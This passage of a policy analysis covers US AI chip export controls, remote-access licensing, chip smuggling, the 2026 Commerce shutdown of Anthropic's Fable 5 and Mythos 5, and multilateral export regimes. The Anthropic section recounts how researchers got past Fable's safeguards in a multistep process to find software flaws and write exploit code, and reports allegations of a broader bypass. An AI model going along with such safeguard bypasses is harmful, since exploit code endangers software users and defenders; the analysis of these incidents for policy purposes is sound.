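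For existing services, the 90 days end on February 17, 2027. BIS's average review took 62 days in 2025, so a data center that applied late, or whose application raised difficult questions, could easily miss the deadline. The Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't settle what happens to an applicant still waiting for an answer. Data centers that continue without a license face unspecified "future export restrictions."

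Some operators' past business may also have needed a license. BIS maintains that an older control already required one where a Chinese company bought the capacity or was the main remote user, meaning it used more than half of the capacity. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable." An operator that relied on BIS's earlier cloud advice might now have to decide whether to report itself.

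Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a delayed or refused license could also affect lenders by reducing a data center's revenue and the value of the chips that secure its loans. These costs extend beyond sales to China, because a lender may charge more wherever it can't tell who a data center's customers will be. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect, so it is hearing formally from these businesses only after imposing the costs.

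The November rule is in some tension with the January rule for the H200. The January rule lets officials approve direct sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, while the November rule requires a data center in Japan to get a license before renting about 760 of the same chips to a Chinese company. The difference partly reflects the newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can rent abroad but can't buy. But the United States can inspect a chip in Japan more easily, and the chip's owner can cut off a customer's access. If limiting risk were the only aim, rented H200s would be treated more leniently than those sold to China.

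### What the controls have cost sellers

Jensen Huang has claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero in 2025, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. He had an interest in emphasizing the loss, and later accounts show that Nvidia still did business with Chinese companies. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 26, 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Because this figure counts customers by headquarters, it can include products used outside China and products that need no license. H200 exports were minimal in the same period.

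China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year before the H20 letter. Nvidia has lost part of that market, but the loss to the company and the country is smaller than the lost sales, because Nvidia can sell those chips elsewhere while demand there exceeds its supply. The H20 charge was so large partly because Nvidia had built those chips for China and other customers had little reason to want them. A sudden control on a product made for one market probably costs more than a control announced in advance on a product that sells everywhere.

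Before the November rule, Nvidia warned that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The company might be right if Chinese customers switch permanently to foreign suppliers. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding such limits, and the rule is too new to test the company's prediction.

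### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders have little information about the trade. Criminal cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network involved in exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

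Voice of America reports that Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including purchase notices and construction contracts, and found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings and electricity, and some of the projects were only plans, so it isn't an estimate of the value of the chips that arrived.

The largest alleged case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. American officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which Megaspeed denies.

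Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, and Singapore and Malaysia opened their own.

The case became a political crisis in the fall of 2026, after the New York Times reported on Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia announced on November 12 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Huang's position is that Megaspeed did not divert chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were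 how Huang had increased Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Even if it diverted none, the case shows why BIS wanted to control remote access. A company could keep every chip in Malaysia, as it had promised in its paperwork, and still supply Chinese developers with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

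Export controls can slow a buyer down even when smuggling is widespread, because smuggled chips cost more, come without normal support and are hard to assemble into very large clusters. Critics often cite smuggling as proof that the controls fail, but it shows weak enforcement rather than failure.

### Effects on Chinese AI and chip making

Chinese developers have described chips as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits and could sell legally until BIS tightened them in October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence that the early limits were too loose than that the controls don't work, the conclusion some commentators have drawn from DeepSeek's later success.

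Supporters of export controls can point out that the best Chinese models are about six months behind and that China has far less computing power, while opponents can say that a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only six months. Both sides are comparing the best models, but a shortage of chips may do more to limit how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developer can run. Distillation also makes the lag harder to interpret, because it reduces the computing power that a Chinese developer needs to catch up.

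The strongest argument against the controls is that they send Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. They probably do, but Chinese policy also contributes. China had been subsidizing its chip industry heavily since 2014, and its government discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them.

Chinese production has also been small. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate controls on chip-making machines help explain why Huawei couldn't make more. Refusing to sell chips while freely selling the machines would help Chinese chipmakers a great deal, because they would have customers and the means to supply them.

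The Trump administration argues that selling the H200 to China will keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips and software, so that Huawei has fewer customers and American technology remains the standard. For that to work, China would have to buy enough H200s to reduce demand for Huawei's chips. By July 2026, it had bought too few to test the theory.

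## The 2026 license requirement on two Anthropic models and the testing that followed

The chip rules set published limits that exporters can check before signing a contract. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two AI models by sending a letter to one company, and no rule specified what would lead to a similar letter to other developers. The department withdrew the license requirement 18 days later. The government has since reviewed new frontier models before release, but as of mid-October it had not published the terms of those reviews.

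### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

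Glasswing had already strained Anthropic's relations with the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Glasswing began in April with an earlier Mythos model and 12 American companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

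The immediate cause of the letter was a report from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

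The next day, officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat." They did not explain the threat, an Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to obtain "an individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

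American citizens could legally have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That might let it obey a similar order in future without shutting out American customers.

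### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter said there was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. S&P Global reports that Under Secretary Kessler later told Congress the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

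In public, officials talked more about the company's behavior. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant step (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026).

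People close to Anthropic dispute this. They told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that the first call contained only a demand to take Fable down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) give an account somewhere in between, in which Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision." An official who wanted Fable offline that afternoon might well have taken a request for time as a refusal.

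The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says that the government tested Fable and explicitly approved its deployment. A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But when Lutnick announced that he was lifting the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5." Officials used "approve" so loosely that Anthropic could have mistaken the end of testing for permission that the government did not intend to give.

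Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the flaws cited in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaws in its tests. Every model the company tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. But Anthropic accepted that the request was a borderline case that Fable's safeguards should have blocked.

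Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every company. Nobody knows how to build a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on such safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls this standard unattainable and warns that it might rule out useful frontier models.

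This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it is less persuasive to an official worried about what Fable's safeguards were blocking. In the earlier worked example, *s* was the share of harm that substitutes would make possible anyway. If Anthropic's tests are right, *s* was close to 1 for the flaws in Amazon's report. It might be far lower for everything the underlying model could do without its safeguards, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

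CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's finding convinced officials that more serious bypasses were coming soon. They seem to have acted on a minor bypass because they saw it as a warning. But the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently capable model, and Commerce did not restrict OpenAI's comparable cybersecurity model, Daybreak.

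### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic gave Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, a copy of the bypass research. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she found that the researchers had asked Claude models to review code with known flaws. Fable refused at first, but they used "a multistep and manual process" to turn its output into scripts that tested whether a repair worked. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

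She is a good witness on this subject because she had earlier advised on how the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control agreement among dozens of countries, should treat hacking tools. But her evidence came from one of the parties, and she could judge from the research how serious its findings were, but not what else Fable might have done.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that asked the government to lift the restrictions and said other commercial and open-weight models could reproduce the reported results. Their agreement is some evidence for this claim, since many of them use such models every day. But they also wanted Fable back for their own work, and CyberScoop does not report that they repeated Amazon's tests.

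The government relied on its own agencies for its checks. A White House official said that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof," but did not say of what. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, later examined Fable's original and improved safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong." If that applies to the original safeguards, it is awkward for the department, which had restricted the model because someone got past them. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's testing, and Anthropic was negotiating with the department.

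The most serious allegation, reported by Fox Business, is that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If true, this would have been a strong reason for urgent action, but it is also the least supported allegation. Anthropic says nobody has found such a general bypass, and CyberScoop reports that outside research has not shown one. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also mentions a report that a Chinese group had accessed the model. Proof of that access would support the fear of diversion much better than Amazon's finding does.

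Outsiders have therefore partly supported Anthropic's claim that the reported bypass was minor. They have not tested Kessler's assessment of the wider risk and cannot determine what was said on the telephone.

### What Anthropic gave for the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington the weekend after the letter, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. On June 26, Lutnick lifted part of the requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex to his second letter and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time."

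The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable stayed restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted their knowledge of the users more than they trusted the safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, and Fable returned for users worldwide on July 1. His letter, as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter defined no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right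 to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm was not neutral, since it had represented Legion, the company that sued over the order.

The most visible concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic trained it to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report and says it stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. No independent tester has published a check of the 99% figure. The figure also covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would handle a new one.

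The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests, flagging more of the routine coding and debugging that customers pay for, though Anthropic has not said how much more. A programmer asking for help with a bug may use almost the same words as an attacker looking for a way in. Anthropic had already built what it calls a safety margin into Fable's classifiers, setting them to block many requests that were probably innocent so that a small mistake would let through something harmless.

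If Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed nothing new, these extra refusals inconvenience customers and add very little security. The government gained more from the access it obtained. Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they could test both before release. It also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with them before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

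Some of this continued Anthropic's nearly two years of cooperation with government testers, but the company was in a weak position to refuse the rest. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in its latest funding round, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its best products were offline. Bove notes that even the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the share sale.

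### Four measures of a bypass

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has proposed four measures and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane compares the scheme to the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
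|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works only for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack still takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

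By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. Moussouris's description suggests it would also score low on ease of weaponization. Discoverability is less clear, because Amazon's researchers are specialists but found the technique within two days of Fable's release.

These measures would be a better basis for licensing decisions than an argument over the telephone. Capability gain resembles the foreign-availability test in export law, but it also counts domestic substitutes. A model's capability-gain score would fall as other models improved, so a restriction based on it could lapse once the restriction was no longer useful. None of the measures includes the developer's revenue, so a license rule based on them could work as a risk limit, as long as officials did not relax it for commercially valuable products.

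Such a rule would also need a way to combine the scores. If officials rated each measure from 0 to 10, a bypass that scored 10 for capability gain and 1 on the other three measures would average 3.25, while one that scored 4 on all four would average 4. A rule based on averages would treat the second as worse, even if the first could help an expert shut down a power grid. Anthropic's proposal reserves its fastest response for the most severe class of bypass, but the company has not yet published a formula or a cut-off.

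The measures are poorly suited to the initial decision to grant a license. Officials would have to make that decision before release, when they may not know of any bypass to score. The measures also don't account for who the customer is. A foreign intelligence service that obtained Mythos through a front company might not need a bypass, and that scenario was closer to the danger named in Lutnick's letter.

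They would work better as a license condition. The government could allow foreign access only if the developer agreed to report any bypass above a certain score within a day and switch off the affected ability until it had a fix. An independent tester would have to confirm the score, because a developer has reason to rate its own bypasses low and a competitor has reason to rate them high. Anthropic and the government would still have argued on June 12, but about a score they could both examine.

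### The executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, a week before Fable's release. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before releasing it. They also work with officials to choose "trusted partners," organizations that receive a model before the public does. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models."

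The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Just Security notes that the President couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the order invoked none. Ten days later, Commerce used a separate law to stop access to a model already on the market. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case.

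The threat of another letter makes it harder for a developer to decline the voluntary review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials intervened after release without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Both criticisms are fair, although the government had tested Fable before its release.

OpenAI's next release showed how the voluntary system could work. On June 26, the day Commerce allowed Mythos back, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news." Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the limited release a "short-term step" while the company worked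 with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases."

The government had only asked OpenAI to limit the release, so the company could in theory have refused, but its main competitor had lost its best products two weeks earlier. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay lasted less than two weeks, shorter than the 30 days in the order and far shorter than an average export license review.

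CNBC's sources said that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The White House's denial that it approves releases does not directly contradict this, because approving a release is different from choosing its first users. However, the developer would see little practical difference if officials could delay the list of users.

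### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August and kept it classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, on its contents. The framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security and exempts open ones. The tests are also secret. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a secure environment that several officials can access, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it.

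The exemption for open models follows the pattern of the 2025 weights control. It spares small developers and researchers, and the government would struggle to review models published in China. But if this account is right, an American developer that published the weights of a very capable model would face less review than one that kept them on its own servers, where it could still fix a fault.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He wrote on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that has called on Congress to take charge of the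 issue.

The voluntary framework can reasonably be described as "de facto" licensing in its practical effect, because developers submit models, officials influence the release date and the first users, and a company that refuses has reason to fear an export letter. But a formal license would also bind the government. BIS must give reasons when it intends to refuse an ordinary export license, and the applicant can appeal. Developers under the voluntary framework have no published right to reasons or an appeal.

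### Foreign access after the withdrawal

Foreign customers got Fable back on July 1, but most could not use Mythos. National Law Review reported in mid-July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reported that Anthropic and the administration were working on an expansion of Glasswing that Anthropic had earlier said would reach 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. At the start of July, the European Union was still negotiating for Mythos but had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

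As of December 2026, no published export rule sets terms for foreign use of a hosted frontier model, so a hospital in Toronto or a bank in Seoul depends on the developer's own policy and on whatever officials ask the developer to do. Foreign governments and companies can't read the framework to find out whether it treats them differently from American ones.

Foreign buyers have reason to count this uncertainty against American suppliers. A company that builds a product on an American model could lose access to the model in an afternoon, as Legion's developers in Canada did. Spencer Fane advises customers to cover such a shutdown in their contracts and have a second model ready. A Chinese open-weight model is an obvious choice for that backup.

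### Where commercial interests come in

Lutnick said the work on Fable would "strengthen America's leadership in AI," so commercial and industrial aims were part of the government's stated reasons for bringing the model back. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much those aims counted or whether an equally risky model from a less important company would have returned as quickly.

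Commerce stopped one of the country's most valuable products within three days of its release, so it doesn't appear to have gone easy on Anthropic as a valuable exporter. Under the weighing rule for exports, revenue is a reason to approve a sale, but in this negotiation the prospect of losing revenue mattered more as pressure on the company, and it helped officials obtain concessions. Every day offline reduced Anthropic's sales and made its share sale harder, which gave it a strong incentive to accept terms it might have resisted in court.

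Being on a list of trusted partners is also a commercial advantage. A security company that can use Mythos weeks before its competitors can sell a better service, and a software company can repair its products first. Officials may have chosen the more than 100 American organizations for good defensive reasons, since Anthropic says the first group operates and defends critical infrastructure. But the choice left foreign competitors and smaller American companies waiting, unable to see what would have qualified them.

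Other companies' interests can also affect the evidence the government receives. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so reporting the bypass went against its immediate financial interest and deserves some credit. A future report might come from a direct competitor. If one telephone call about a minor bypass can set off a shutdown, rivals have a reason to look hard for bypasses in each other's models and report them directly to the government. That could improve security, but only if someone competent and independent checks how serious each finding is before the government acts.

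The Center for American Progress is more worried about favoritism. It imagines officials naming one political party a trusted partner before an election, or holding back a model that competes with a company in which the President's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but it points to the administration's long feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denies any connection between that dispute and the June order. Publishing the criteria would let others judge whether Anthropic received the same treatment as OpenAI.

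The costs to the wider industry are harder to measure. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members told Commerce that its action raised important questions for American competitiveness. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Chinese developers were already gaining customers before June, so later growth in their sales won't by itself show that Commerce's action caused it.

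Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, objects that the government is being inconsistent. He wrote on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos also had "a permissive policy for exporting high-end AI semiconductors to China," in return for a share of the proceeds. The government could argue that a hacking tool is a more immediate danger than a chip, but that defense would be more convincing if officials had explained the comparison in either case.

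### The case for speed and discretion

There are good reasons to let officials act quickly and keep some things private. If someone found a general bypass for a model as capable as Mythos, attackers around the world could use it within hours, but a new regulation takes months. A letter takes effect at once and applies only to the model in question. It is also easy to reverse for hosted models, because the developer can switch them back on, as Anthropic did.

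Secrecy can also protect the tests. Developers can train a model to do well on published questions without making it safer, and a detailed account of a bypass would teach attackers how to use the bypass. Officials may also have intelligence about a foreign military that they can't reveal without exposing a source. Such intelligence could justify action even when the public evidence looks weak, which is one reason to be cautious about concluding that the June order was baseless.

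Critics of the order accept much of this and object mainly to how the government used its power. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict models. In its protest on the day of the order, Anthropic also supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as it came through a transparent statutory process.

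The need to act quickly explains the short first letter better than the months of silence that followed. Officials could have suspended access on June 12 and published their reasons a week later, leaving out the technique and any classified sources. An emergency order could also expire after 30 days unless a second agency agreed to renew it. This rule would not have affected the June restriction, which lasted 18 days, but it would stop Commerce from keeping a longer one in place on its own. The interagency review that Kessler said was unnecessary could take place during those 30 days.

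The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish which models it reviews, how long a review lasts, what kinds of dangerous ability would delay a release and how a developer can appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, the agency could publish a control in a holding category of the Commerce Control List, so that all developers could see the threshold.

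## How multilateral export regimes and codes of conduct work

Any threshold BIS published for AI models would bind only exporters under American jurisdiction. Another government could then license the export of the same kind of model to a buyer the United States had refused. Approving an essentially identical export that another state has refused is called undercutting. Exporting states have made agreements to prevent it since 1949, at first for industrial machinery and later for reactors, missiles and spyware.

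### The temptation to sell

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, make the only spyware that a repressive government wants to buy. All figures are invented. The contract would bring in $50 million in profit, which the two countries would split evenly if both approved the sale. The buyer would use the spyware against both countries' diplomats and journalists, costing each country $30 million no matter who sold it.

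| Results in millions of dollars | Southland refuses | Southland sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland refuses** | Northland 0, Southland 0 | Northland −30, Southland +20 |
| **Northland sells** | Northland +20, Southland −30 | Northland −5, Southland −5 |

Northland does better by selling whether or not Southland sells. If Southland refuses, Northland gains $20 million by selling and nothing by refusing. If Southland sells, Northland loses $5 million by selling and $30 million by refusing. Southland faces the same choice, so both sell, and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

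An agreement can help by penalizing undercutting. Suppose a country that undercuts the other loses $25 million worth of cooperation on other projects. Northland would then take a net loss of $5 million by selling after Southland had refused, so it would do better to refuse too. But if Southland sells, Northland still does better by selling. The penalty works only if each government believes the other is refusing, so many agreements require members to tell each other about refusals. Members also need a common list of controlled items. Otherwise Northland could refuse to export a program as spyware while Southland approved it as a tool for testing networks.

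Expecting to deal with each other again can deter governments from undercutting, as a formal penalty would. If Southland responded to one undercut by selling freely from then on, Northland would gain $20 million at once but lose $5 million on each later contract, so four more contracts would wipe out the gain. A minister who expected to leave office before then might still approve the sale.

None of this helps if a country outside the agreement sells good spyware to anyone, because buyers refused by Northland and Southland could then get it there, and the two countries would only lose the profit.

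### From a veto to a notice

The main agreements differ most in what a member has to do before it makes a sale that others oppose.

| Agreement | Members | What they share | What they accept | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | 17 | Lists and proposed exports | Any member can veto a listed export to a communist country | No common penalty |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 48 | Lists and refusals | Conditions on nuclear sales; consultation before undercutting | Members can meet and object |
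| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 | A list and refusals | A strong presumption of denial for the largest systems; respect for other members' refusals | No common penalty |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 42 | Two lists, refusals and some sales | Control of listed items, with each sale left to the exporting state | No common penalty |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | More than 140 | Yearly declarations and launch notices | Restraint in missile programs | No common penalty |

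The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) came closest to removing the temptation to approve exports for commercial gain. The United States and its West European allies created it to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined soon afterwards. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a listed item, so a US objection could block a French company's sale to the Soviet Union.

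CoCom had no treaty and no penalties of its own, but the United States was willing to punish violators. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described simpler equipment in its license application. After the sale came to light, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan and Norway also tightened their own controls. They had good reason to, since both depended on the American military for defense and on American customers for much of their trade.

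Members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and replaced it two years later with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia joined the new body, and no member kept a veto over another's exports. The arrangement's founding text makes the decision to approve or refuse a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State," and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal must notify the other members within 60 days, and preferably within 30. The member that refused may therefore learn of the undercutting only after the buyer has its license. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, contrasts this with CoCom's rule against undercutting.

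Wassenaar gives its members a common control list and some information, but does almost nothing itself to penalize sales. Its lists are still useful because members write them into national law, and violators can go to prison. But updating the lists requires consensus, which has been harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024, the United States put controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment without waiting for Wassenaar to agree, and let companies ship these items without a license to countries that had adopted the same controls.

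The missile regime requires more of its members but covers a narrower range of goods. Besides the presumption of denial, it bans transfers of factories for making the largest systems, and its members promise to honor each other's export refusals. American law also lets the President sanction foreign companies that trade in listed missile technology, a penalty the regime itself lacks. The regime has been less successful at recruiting suppliers. SIPRI (2022) describes a stalemate over admitting new members and notes that only three countries have used a 2014 procedure for following the rules without joining. China, which sells armed drones, applied to join in 2004 and is still not a member.

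The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Its members consult before approving an export that another member has refused. Since 1992 they have agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) doesn't recognize as a nuclear-weapon state unless international inspectors can examine all its nuclear facilities. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors even though 32 of the group's 34 members had objected, which was about as strong a response as the group could make.

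The Hague Code has far more members than the other agreements, but its members commit to much less. Subscribers declare their missile policies every year and give notice before launching a missile or space rocket, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The code has no control list and no procedure for refusals. It also has no compliance procedure, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) notes, and no one verifies the declarations.

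Launch notices can prevent a dangerous mistake, such as taking a test for an attack, but they don't make selling missiles less profitable. SIPRI counted at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022, down from 34 when the code began, but the number of missile types had increased. The fall can't be credited to the code, because some states were retiring old Soviet missiles. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, still called the code a unique tool for building confidence in May 2026, when no treaty limited the spread or use of missiles.

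### When members want the sale

A powerful member that wants to make a forbidden sale can ask the others for an exception or reinterpret the rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exception in 2008. India had never joined the NPT and would not let inspectors into its military facilities, so the group's 1992 rule barred members from selling it reactors. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner, partly to balance China. American, French and Russian companies also hoped to build reactors there.

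All 45 members of the group at the time had to agree. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted but gave way on September 6, after the United States pressed them hard and India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons again. India also agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors.

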